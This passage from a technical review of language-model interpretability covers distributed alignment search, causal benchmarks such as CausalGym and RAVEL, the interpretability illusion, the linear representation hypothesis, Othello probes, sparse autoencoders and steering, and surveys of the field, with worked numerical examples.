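The 2021 method swaps whole sets of neurons. The hidden state at "cabinet" may encode the number of "keys" and the number of "cabinet" in the same neurons, and then no set of neurons corresponds to the subject alone. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, solved this with *distributed alignment search* (DAS). It rotates the coordinate system so that the variable gets axes of its own, swaps the values on those axes, and rotates back. For a single axis *a* of length one, this amounts to

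patched state = base + (source · a − base · a) a

Take a base state (3, 1) from a sentence with a plural subject, a source state (−2, −1) from one with a singular subject, and the axis (0.6, 0.8):

| | State | Value on the axis (0.6, 0.8) | Value on the perpendicular axis (−0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (3, 1) | 2.6 | −1.8 |
| Source | (−2, −1) | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| Patched | (0.24, −2.68) | −2.0 | −1.8 |

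Both original coordinates change, but the value on the perpendicular axis stays at −1.8, so the swap preserves whatever the model stores there. Replacing the whole state would have changed that value to 1.0. The swap sets the first value to −2.0, which the model computed on a real input, whereas reflection would have set it to −2.6. However, the model may never produce −2.0 and −1.8 together.

DAS finds the axes by gradient descent. At each step it performs a swap, compares the model's output with the output the algorithm predicts, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the difference. The model's weights stay fixed. The researcher chooses the layer and the number of axes, though a variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the number of axes.

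A probe for the number of the subject is trained only on labels such as "plural", so it can find a direction that has no effect on the model's choice of verb. DAS is trained on the model's behaviour, which rules out directions with no effect, but it may find one that changes the verb for some unrelated reason. Defining an edit by its effect on the output, as Khorasani and colleagues do, has the same problem. DAS is more constrained, because one fixed set of axes has to work for every pair of inputs, using only values that the model produced, but testing on new pairs is still essential.

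Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on two tasks. In the first, a small network received two pairs of objects and had to output "true" if the objects were equal in both pairs or in neither, and "false" otherwise. In the second, BERT had to predict whether one sentence followed from another that differed in a single word, sometimes under negation. The algorithm for each task had two variables, and the table gives the interchange intervention accuracy for both together.

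| Task and layer | DAS (%) | Search over sets of neurons (%) | Neurons closest to the DAS axes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equalities, layer 1 | 100 | 60 | 73 |
| Negation and word relation, BERT layer 9 | 100 | 56 | 51 |

These results are the best of three runs, and the DAS figures for both tasks come from the training pairs, so overfitting may explain part of the gap. Even so, researchers who searched only among neurons would have rejected both algorithms.

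A perfect score does not mean that the network has computed the variable at that point. Suppose an adding network stores (1, 2, 3) in three coordinates and sums them only at the end. Swapping along the axis halfway between the first two coordinates, with (4, 5, 6) as the source, gives (4, 5, 3). The output is 12, as the algorithm predicts, although the network had not yet added x and y when the swap was made. Geiger and colleagues found that BERT was similarly storing two words, such as "dog" and "mammal", side by side where it had seemed to represent the relation between them. A second rotation split the supposed relation variable into parts that identified each word with 97% to 98% accuracy. In the equality network, the same test scored about 50%, which is chance, so that network did compute whether the objects were equal.

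Geiger and colleagues also applied DAS to untrained networks with random weights. It could not raise accuracy above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. They take these results as a sign that DAS cannot create behaviour out of nothing. The results are less reassuring for language models, whose states have thousands of dimensions.

### CausalGym

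Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared DAS with probes and other methods on 29 English grammatical tasks, using Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. Each task has pairs of grammatical openings that call for different continuations, such as "The author near the senators" (*is*) and "The authors near the senators" (*are*). Each method supplies one axis for every layer and position, learned from 400 examples, and the benchmark swaps the value on that axis in 100 new ones. If the base sentence calls for "are" and the source for "is", the effect of a swap is

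effect = log( P(are) / P(is) before × P(is) / P(are) after )

If the two verbs have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 before the swap, and 0.35 and 0.65 after it, the effect is log(4 × 1.86) = 2.01. A model's score is the effect at the most effective position in each layer, averaged over layers and tasks.

Because DAS trains on the model's output, Arora and colleagues adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. They replaced the two correct continuations with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give" and repeated the experiment. Selectivity here is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control task.

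| Axis | Effect, 410M | Selectivity, 410M | Effect, 6.9B | Selectivity, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.24 | 3.96 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.69 | 4.20 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between class averages | 3.22 | 3.33 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Direction of greatest variation | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
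| Whole state replaced | 4.16 | 4.45 | 4.20 | 4.36 |

DAS has by far the largest effects, but subtracting the control removes most or all of its advantage over a probe in models of every size. In models with 160 million weights or more, the probe is more selective. This result counts against a method that Potts, one of the authors, had helped to develop.

Stranger still, swapping the one axis found by DAS has more than twice the effect of replacing the entire state with the one from the source sentence (last row). In the 6.9B model, on a task where "No" at the start of a sentence should lead to "ever" and "The" to "never", DAS had an effect of 15.05, against 6.91 for the whole state, but a selectivity of only 1.04. DAS had evidently learned to push the output further than any real sentence of this kind does, and could do so almost as well for "dog" and "give".

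The results for agreement are much better. On sentences like the one about the author and the senators, which have the same structure as "The keys to the cabinet", the effects in the 6.9B model were 4.93 for DAS, 4.16 for the probe and 4.56 for replacing the whole state. The probe's single direction, found from labels alone, therefore accounts for about nine tenths of the effect of replacing the state. This is direct evidence that a probe for the subject's grammatical number can find information the model uses.

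A direction that is good for reading a property may be poor for changing it. Linear discriminant analysis also starts from the difference between class averages, but adjusts it for how the features vary together, and swapping along its directions worked barely better than swapping along random ones. The earlier LEACE example suggests why. A plural state (2, 1) and the matching singular state (0, 1) differ only in the first coordinate. The direction (1, −1) separates the classes perfectly because it cancels out the unrelated feature. But swapping along it changes both coordinates, turning (2, 1) into (1, 2), which is neither plural nor singular. Swapping along the difference between the averages gives (0, 1), the matching singular state.

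The same reasoning may explain a finding that Arora and colleagues leave unexplained. In the 70M model, a strong penalty on large weights raised the effect of the probe's direction from 1.72 to 2.70. Such a penalty pulls the probe's direction towards the difference between the class averages. Researchers who tune probes only for accuracy may miss the direction the model uses.

Arora and colleagues also used the swaps to follow information through Pythia 1B. In "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the word "No" makes "any" a likely continuation. Information about the negation moved to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers and to "landed" in the later ones. Early in training, the model moved this information directly from the start of the sentence to the end, and the intermediate positions came into use in separate stages. DAS and the probe largely agreed on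 which positions mattered at each layer, so this account does not depend on the excess effects of DAS.

### Isolating one attribute from others

A swap can change the intended property and others too. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark for this problem, *RAVEL*, from facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a feature found in Llama 2 7B stores a city's continent. The researcher runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and swaps in the feature's value from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change to "Asia", but the same swap in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French".

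The *cause* score is how often the intended attribute changes to the source's value, and the *isolation* score is how often the other attributes stay the same. The final score is their average. Replacing the whole state changes all the attributes, so it can't score much above 50%. One test used new entities and the other used new sentence templates.

| Method | Trained on | New entities (%) | New templates (%) |
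|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state replaced | – | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | no labels | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | no labels | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected neurons | outputs after swaps | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | outputs after swaps | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS, also trained for isolation | outputs after swaps | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions without labels. Huang and colleagues then trained a classifier to choose the relevant features, both for this method and for principal components.

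Ordinary DAS does not penalize side effects, so swapping activations in the subspace it found for a city's continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Training for isolation reduced such effects, but no supervised method could fully separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. Some of this overlap may reflect how the model works rather than a failure of the methods. If a model infers a city's language from its country, changing the country should also change the language. Isolation also improved with depth, rising for a city's country from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

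*MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has a track for locating causal variables. Entrants submit a location in the model and a function that divides the activations there into features, and the benchmark tests whether swapping one feature changes the output as expected. DAS did best, while the features of sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons. Both benchmarks thus favour methods trained on the effects of swaps. They also score methods by those effects, which gives DAS an advantage, although testing on new inputs limits this advantage.

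### The interpretability illusion

A swap can produce the predicted output by a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an *interpretability illusion*. It arises when an axis combines two directions, one that varies with the concept but does not influence the output, and a *dormant* one that can influence the output but does not vary with the concept on ordinary inputs.

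Consider a state with three coordinates. The first is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0. The third is again 1 or −1, and the model uses it to choose the verb:

margin of "are" over "is" = third coordinate + 2 × second coordinate

A plural sentence has the state (1, 0, 1) and a margin of 1, and a singular one has (−1, 0, −1) and a margin of −1. Swapping the third coordinate, which the model really uses, changes the plural margin to −1. Swapping along the axis halfway between the first two coordinates gives (0, −1, 1), and the margin is also 1 − 2 = −1. In this second swap, the first coordinate supplies the information about number, and the second carries it to the output. Both axes score 100%, so the training objective of DAS does not favor the one the model uses.

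Makelov and colleagues ask for additional evidence that a subspace is faithful, but do not reject subspace swaps. One possible check is swapping along each of the axis's two components separately. In the example, swapping either component alone has no effect, whereas swapping the third coordinate does. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* repeats the warning and recommends testing patches with varied words, sentence templates and distractors. Such tests are worthwhile, but they would not expose this illusion, because it works equally well in every sentence.

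Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, replied in 2024 that the definition is too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces.

A network that stores two numbers in two units and outputs their sum illustrates the first point. With (1, 4) as the base and (4, 1) as the source, swapping the first unit gives (4, 4) and the correct output, 8. But the axis of the first unit lies halfway between the direction of the sum and the direction of the difference. Swapping along the sum direction alone leaves the output at 5 because both inputs have the same sum, and swapping along the difference direction alone leaves it at 5 because the difference doesn't affect the output. The check would therefore wrongly reject the first unit.

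The sum of two numbers changes from one input to another, while the second coordinate in the first example is 0 on every input. A direction that stays dormant across a wide range of ordinary inputs is therefore a better sign of an illusion than one that has the same value for both inputs in a particular pair. The CausalGym results suggest that the problem occurs in practice, since a dormant pathway would explain how one axis can have a larger effect than the whole state. But other unnatural combinations of values could also produce this effect, so the results do not establish that a dormant pathway is the cause.

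### Alignment maps without limits

DAS uses rotations, which are linear, but the general definition of a distributed interchange intervention in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) allows any reversible transformation of the activations. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, reports that non-linear methods substantially improved results in locating causal variables.

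Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, an unrestricted map can match any neural network to any algorithm. A better score of this kind may therefore mean little, because with such a map causal abstraction no longer distinguishes a correct explanation from an incorrect one.

Suppose, for example, that a network packs its three inputs into a single number, so that (1, 2, 3) becomes 123, and a later layer unpacks the digits and adds all three together. The network never computes x + y separately, and with only one coordinate there is nothing to rotate. But a complex map can translate 123 into three values: the sum of the first two digits (3), the first digit (1) and the last digit (3). Swapping in the sum from 456 changes the first value to 9. Since the first digit is still 1, the second must now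 be 8, so the map translates the values back to 183. The network then adds 1 + 8 + 3 and outputs 12, as the algorithm predicts, so the researcher attributes to the network an addition that the map did.

Researchers had already debated this problem for powerful probes. Tiago Pimentel, who is also an author of the 2025 proof, had argued with colleagues in 2020 that if every sentence has a different hidden state, a strong enough probe can recover any property that the sentence determines. The 2025 proof shows that causal methods have the same problem when the alignment map is unrestricted, even though the map must both read the hidden state and write a new one from which the model's own later layers produce the right output.

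The remedies are similar too. CausalGym uses arbitrary words as a control for DAS, much as random labels are used for probes, and researchers could report accuracy for several families of maps, from simple to complex, as Pareto probing does. Testing on new inputs helps detect maps that memorise, but the map in the example follows a rule and would work on many new inputs. Sutter and colleagues conclude that without the restriction to linear maps, there is no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. That restriction makes the result depend on the assumption that models encode concepts linearly, which needs separate evidence.

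## Concepts as directions and sparse features, from 2022

The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Linear probes, concept activation vectors and DAS all depend on some version of it. The idea goes back to static word embeddings. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that "king" minus "queen" gives nearly the same vector as "man" minus "woman", so a single direction seemed to represent gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues with popularizing the term, and counts 11 new papers that used it in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

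A single counterexample refutes the strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent all features as directions. The weak form is only that they represent some features this way, so no counterexample can refute it. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset, and whether it means that a linear probe can read the feature or that changing the feature changes the output as predicted. The choice of dataset alone can decide the result. For example, GloVe, a set of static embeddings, solved 75% of the word analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one.

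### Directions for reading and for changing a concept

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out how a direction for reading a concept relates to a direction for changing it. Each logit is the final hidden state h multiplied by that token's output weights u, so

logit("are") − logit("is") = h · (u("are") − u("is"))

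The difference between the two sets of output weights is a direction for reading grammatical number, because the further h lies along it, the more probability the model gives "are" relative to the other word. Park and colleagues define a concept as having a linear representation if all pairs of words that differ only in that concept give the same direction.

Imagine a model whose final hidden state has two numbers and whose output weights are as follows:

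| | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|
| **Present** | "is": (−2, −1) | "are": (0, 1) |
| **Past** | "was": (0, −1) | "were": (2, 1) |

Going from singular to plural adds (2, 2) in both rows, so the reading direction for number is (1, 1). Going from present to past adds (2, 0) in both columns. If a researcher adds (1, 1) to the hidden state, the margin of "are" over "is" rises by 4, but the margin of "were" over "are" rises by 2, so the edit also pushes the model towards the past tense. For changing number, (0, 1) is better than the reading direction, because adding it raises the margin of "are" over "is" by 2 and does not affect tense.

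Park and colleagues derive a formula that converts one into the other:

changing direction = C⁻¹ × reading direction

C is the covariance matrix of the output weights over the whole vocabulary. In the example, C has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the formula turns (1, 1) into (0, 1). The formula relies on the assumption that concepts which can vary freely, such as number and tense, are uncorrelated across the vocabulary.

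"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" reports tests of 27 concepts in LLaMA 2 7B, including plural nouns and third-person verb endings. For 26 of them, the vector differences between matched words pointed in a common direction much more than those between random words. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. Adding the direction for changing gender to the model's representation of "Long live the" made "queen" the most probable next word. In a similar test, this direction raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" without making "King" more likely than "king".

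The theory covers only the final layer, where the output weights apply directly. Lee and colleagues point out that most experiments find the clearest linear encodings in the middle layers, and nobody has explained why. They also cite work that weakens Park and colleagues' finding that the directions for unrelated concepts were nearly perpendicular after the covariance adjustment. Random vectors are also nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

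### Directions across languages

A direction for a grammatical property can work in more than one language. In Gemma 2B, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a direction for the grammatical number of English subjects and used it to switch Spanish verbs between singular and plural. Languages could share directions more easily if the model encoded which language a text is in separately from its grammar.

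Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, applied Park and colleagues' method to language identity in Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They used word translations to estimate a direction for each of the 28 pairs among eight Germanic and Romance languages. Directions for pairs with no language in common were mostly close to perpendicular. The exceptions reflected similarities between the languages; for example, the direction from Italian to Portuguese also partly separated French text from Spanish. This pattern is better evidence of structure than the near-perpendicular pairs, which could arise by chance. Adding the directions shifted the logits of individual words but gave only limited control over the language of generated text.

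### Othello and the choice of labels

Experiments with the board game Othello show how much a conclusion about linearity can depend on the researcher's labels. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares and capture each other's discs by enclosing them in a row. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games. Its input was only the list of moves, such as "E3", not the board. Its top prediction was an illegal move in 0.01% of cases. The error rate was still only 0.02% for a model trained without one of the four possible opening moves, so this accuracy did not come from memorising games.

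They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time on the trained network, compared with about 25% on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board in a non-linear form.

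In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same model using the labels "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, instead of "black" and "white".

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| One hidden layer | black, white, empty | 98.7 |
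| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

Suppose one coordinate is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and another is 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A disc is black when the two coordinates have the same sign, which no weighted sum of them can express. A linear probe for colour would then do no better than chance on occupied squares. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that classified all of these and half of the rest correctly would score about 53 + 23.5 = 76.5%, close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues report.

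They also tested whether the model uses the board state that the linear probe reads. They edited the model's state as if one disc had changed sides and compared its predictions with the moves that would then be legal. Without an edit, the predictions had 2.72 errors per position on average. Gradient edits with the non-linear probe reduced this to 0.12, and adding the linear probe's direction at every layer reduced it to 0.10. The model therefore uses this board state, although perhaps not for every prediction, since late in the game the correct legal moves were often readable at an earlier layer than the complete board.

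A failed linear probe rules out only a linear encoding of the property as the researcher has labelled it. In grammar, for example, if a model recorded whether a noun matches the subject in number instead of whether the noun is plural, a linear probe for "plural" could fail even though the information was there in a simple form.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

In both Othello studies, someone had to think of the labels first. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without any labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state h as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

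z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b₂

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either off (zᵢ = 0) or on to some degree. The vectors dᵢ are the learned directions, and there are usually many more of them than there are numbers in h. Training adjusts W₁, b₁, b₂ and the directions to minimise

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term penalises an inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises active features. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest values of z, or set every value below a learned threshold to zero.

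An autoencoder might have three directions of length one, (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), and no constant terms. It can reconstruct the state (2.2, 1.6) as 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (1, 0), with activations z = (2, 1, 0), or as about 4.33 × (1, 0) + 2.67 × (−0.8, 0.6), with z = (0, 4.33, 2.67). Both reconstructions are exact, but the activations add up to 3 in the first and 7 in the second, so training favours the first. The loss does not depend on what the model's later layers do with the state, so this preference does not show whether the model computes with those same parts.

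Sparse features are learned without labels, so researchers have to label them afterwards. They usually give a language model the texts in which a feature is most active and ask it to describe what the texts have in common. They can then test the description by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the hidden state. In the best-known case, Templeton and colleagues reported in 2024 that increasing a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge made Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet write about the bridge. Steering shows that a direction can influence the output, but not that the model uses it when processing ordinary text, because a large added vector may act through a pathway that is normally inactive.

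### Comparisons with simpler methods

If these features are the concepts a model works with, they should also make good inputs for a probe, especially when there is little data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or happy tweets. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a linear classifier on them. They compared this classifier with five standard ones trained on the hidden state itself.

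Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a researcher who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data and applies it to new data. With plenty of balanced data, this researcher would choose sparse features for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would be slightly lower than if sparse features had not been an option. Sparse features also didn't improve average performance when data was scarce, classes were unequal in size or labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language, they often did worse than ordinary logistic regression. In two of the three such tasks that the team examined closely, keeping only the feature with the most relevant description improved the result. Some of the selected features evidently reflected coincidences in the training texts.

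*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering. It used 500 concept descriptions from existing sparse autoencoders for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of which expressed it. The simplest method subtracts the average state of texts without the concept from the average state of texts with it, giving a vector w. The product h · w detects the concept in a state h, and adding αw to the state steers the model towards the concept. To score steering, another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a response rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and one that ignores the instruction scores 0.

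Difference vectors were among the best methods for detecting concepts, while sparse autoencoders were not competitive at detection or steering. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model best, followed by fine-tuning. Among the methods that edit hidden states, only a new one from the same researchers came close. It trains a single direction for both detection and steering.

The comparison favours the trained methods in one respect. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts with the concept, and Gemma wrote the training texts without it, so a difference vector may partly capture the writing model's style. Wu and colleagues limited this advantage by including difficult test texts, also written by GPT-4o mini, that used related words in another sense.

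A sparse autoencoder can also do badly because a good feature has a poor description. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled the features with a supervised procedure and came close to AxBench's fine-tuning reference. The directions may therefore be better than the 2025 results suggested, and much of the weakness may have been in how they were labelled. But if sparse autoencoders need supervision to find the right feature, they lose part of their advantage over probes. Combined with the results on RAVEL and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where DAS did better, these studies suggest that sparse autoencoders are most useful when the researcher does not yet know what to look for.

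### Whether models use what probes read

Several studies from 2026 measured both how well a probe can read information from a model's hidden states and how much the model uses that information. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight points in their training. At each point, Xun trained a linear probe to read the answers to simple questions from the hidden state. Xun then added the probe's direction, scaled to length one, to the hidden state at the same layer and measured the change in the answer's logit relative to the best alternative.

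The probes scored at least 0.99 by step 1,000 in every model, where 0.5 is chance. The model's own output took much longer to separate right from wrong answers. In the largest model, its score started at 0.52 and passed 0.9 only at the last point measured. Adding the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. It lowered the correct answer's logit in four and raised it in one. Xun concludes that a probe can read information long before that information becomes causal.

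That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The largest effect of any edit was a change of 0.016 in the logit margin, which the tests could not have detected in the two largest models, where measurement noise was 0.029 and 0.033. The results also could not settle either of the two preregistered hypotheses about when control would emerge. Probes that are nearly perfect at step 1,000 may be detecting the wording of the prompts, which a comparison with an untrained network could have revealed. In CausalGym, which used fully trained Pythia models, swapping in values from real sentences along a probe's direction had large effects on grammatical predictions. Those swaps were made at the positions where they mattered most. Xun's results do show that a near-perfect probe need not supply a useful direction for a small, fixed edit.

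Wang and colleagues' measure of how sensitive a Pythia model's prediction error is to a probe's directions, which they call *concept energy*, also bears on this question:

energy = log₂(share / chance) − log₂(control share / chance)

Here the share is the proportion of the squared loss gradient that lies along the probe's directions. For instance, one direction in a space of 1,024 dimensions has a chance share of 1/1,024. If the real direction's share is 8/1,024 and the control direction's is 2/1,024, the energy is 3 − 1 = 2.

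Their test of subject-verb agreement used a model with 410 million weights and sentences with one to four attractors. The probe predicted the number of the coming verb from the state at the word before it. The probe's selectivity rose fastest around step 300, concept energy first peaked around step 360, and the model's accuracy on a separate agreement test rose fastest around step 1,400. Here too, the probe seems to detect the number before the model uses it correctly. But the last word before the verb is enough to predict the verb's number 84.7% of the time in this dataset, and the probe passed that level only after about 1,000 steps. Its early improvement may therefore reflect the last word, and the model may have begun to represent the subject's number at nearly the same time as it began to get agreement right.

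The order of events also depends on how one defines them. The first peak in energy usually came before the steepest rise in selectivity, but the point at which half the total energy had accumulated came before that rise for only 4 of the 12 concepts in each model. Wang and colleagues say that their measure is not evidence that a model uses a concept. One of their comparisons does separate what can be read from the hidden states from what the model uses. The model's predictions were closest to plain token frequencies at step 256 and then moved away from them, but token frequency remained just as easy to read from the hidden states.

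### Separate circuits for encoding and output

*Concept-targeted attribution*, which Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) introduced in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, asks which parts of a model make a probe succeed. It begins by replacing the feed-forward parts with *transcoders*. These resemble sparse autoencoders, but they learn to reproduce the output of a feed-forward part from its input:

feed-forward output ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

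Each fᵢ is the activity of a feature, and dᵢ is the direction it adds. Researchers can trace which features contributed to a chosen value. Earlier researchers traced contributions to the logit of the next token, while Palit and colleagues also traced contributions to a probe's score. For "The keys to the cabinet", researchers could use this method to find which features let the probe detect the subject's grammatical number, regardless of which verb the model produced.

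They traced both targets in Gemma 2 2B for four concepts and removed the features that appeared in only one of the two circuits, or in both. These are the results for toxicity and truthfulness:

| Features removed | Toxicity: probe score | Toxicity: next token changed (%) | Truthfulness: probe score | Truthfulness: next token changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0 | 41.9 | 0 |
| Only in the probe's circuit | 41.3 | 0 | 29.8 | 25 |
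| Only in the token's circuit | 101.8 | 100 | 41.8 | 100 |
| In both circuits | 36.5 | 38 | 2.9 | 67 |

Palit and colleagues conclude that a model uses different mechanisms to encode a concept and to produce its output. For toxicity, the second and third rows support this, and Llama 3.2 1B showed the same pattern. But the features in these rows were selected because they contributed to one target and not the other, so a clean separation is partly to be expected. Features shared by both circuits affected the toxicity score at least as much as those found only in the probe's circuit. For truthfulness, most of the score depended on the shared features, and in the Llama model, removing the features found only in the probe's circuit had almost no effect. The next token is also a narrow measure of behaviour, since a model may represent toxicity so that it can choose its words several tokens later.

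### Directions for hierarchies of concepts

The way researchers find a direction can affect how well it changes the model's output. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied chains such as Tokyo, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia in two Llama and two Qwen3 models. Their data covered places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. They used derivatives to approximate the model's computation from "Tokyo" to "Japan" as a linear map, then inverted the map to get a direction for "part of Japan". Their main baseline was a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained on labelled hidden states.

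They scored *accuracy*, the share of items for which the directions identified the right parent, and *causality*, the share of edits that made a new parent more probable than the old one. On Llama 3.1 8B, their method scored 0.75 for accuracy and 0.56 for causality, compared with 0.55 and 0.35 for the classifier. Random directions of the same length had a causality of 0.001. High accuracy did not guarantee high causality. In Qwen3 14B, the directions for organisms had an accuracy of 0.80 but a causality of 0.12.

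They also checked for side effects. Moving Tokyo from Japan to China should leave it in Eastern Asia and Asia, while moving it to France should also change the region and the continent. The figures below are success rates for places in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Edit and prediction tested | Their method | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| New country in the same region: country changes | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| New country in the same region: continent stays the same | 0.85 | 0.77 |
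| New country on another continent: country changes | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| New country on another continent: continent changes | 0.63 | 0.37 |

Both kinds of score are necessary, because an edit that does nothing preserves everything. Averaging the states of places in each country gave directions that left the continent unchanged in 87% of cases but were the worst at changing anything. Sakata and colleagues' method outperformed the classifier most when several levels had to change together. This suggests that directions derived from the model's computation are better for changing its output than directions derived from labels alone, although most edits to the country still failed.

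### Features that are not linear

Lee and colleagues list several features that do not correspond to a single direction. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie on a circle. In three other models, the numbers used in addition form a spiral. A small recurrent network stores a token's position by a vector's size instead of its direction. These cases refute the strong form of the hypothesis.

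A probe may not reveal such a shape. If the seven days lie evenly on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other six, so seven linear probes would all succeed. But no single vector moves every day forward by one. The step from Monday to Tuesday points in nearly the opposite direction to the step from Friday to Saturday, so adding it to Friday would not give Saturday. Moving forward a day requires a rotation, which a researcher who found seven accurate probes and tried to steer with their directions could easily miss. DAS could still swap one day for another if it used both dimensions of the circle's plane, because that plane is a linear subspace.

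Some relations are linear only under certain conditions. According to Lee and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues found that a linear map could take a country to its capital but not a company to its chief executive. Relations tended to be linear when their two terms often occurred together in the training text. It remains unclear whether this frequency causes the linearity.

### Descriptions in plain language

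Short labels for sparse features describe a model's internal activity in words and can help to check a probe. In one task, Kantamneni and colleagues trained a probe to recognise English sentences containing the phrase "living room". A language model described the eight features that differed most between the two classes. A second model then ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task, placing a feature for mentions of living rooms first and one for objects and materials in scientific experiments last. This was one of the two tasks in which keeping only the top feature helped on texts unlike the training data.

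A language model could also describe a hidden state without a sparse autoencoder. Unlike an ordinary probe, it could describe concepts that nobody had thought to label. But it is also far more powerful than a linear probe, so the old doubt about powerful probes applies even more strongly. Given a hidden state from "The keys to the cabinet", the describing model might recover the words and use its own knowledge of English to work out that the subject is plural. Its description would be true of the sentence but would not show that the model being studied had represented the subject's number. One test is to change only the number in the hidden state, for example by swapping in the number from "The key to the cabinet", and check whether the description and the studied model's choice of verb change together.

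## How surveys have divided the field, 2019 to 2026

Since 2019, at least ten surveys have sorted the methods for explaining language models, and their authors disagree about how to classify probing. One group treats it as a way to explain single decisions, and others as a way to explain a whole model. Two groups leave it out because they cover only explanations of predictions.

### Surveys of analysis and surveys of explanation

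In 2019, Yonatan Belinkov and James Glass surveyed methods for analysing neural networks that process language. Their survey emphasised methods that uncover what knowledge a model encodes over methods that explain why it makes its predictions, according to *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024). Probing belongs to the first group, and Belinkov later recommended the survey as a comprehensive guide to probing studies up to early 2019. Belinkov and Glass pointed out that a probe shows only a correlation between hidden states and a property.

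A year later, Danilevsky and colleagues wrote for end users and left explanations of a model's general behaviour out of scope. They sorted their 50 papers by the technique that produces the explanation:

- 29 papers score how much each feature of the input, such as a word, contributed to the prediction.
- 8 train a simpler model to imitate the original.
- 7 produce rules, trees or programs that a person can read.
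- 3 point to similar examples.
- 3 show the steps by which the system derived its answer.

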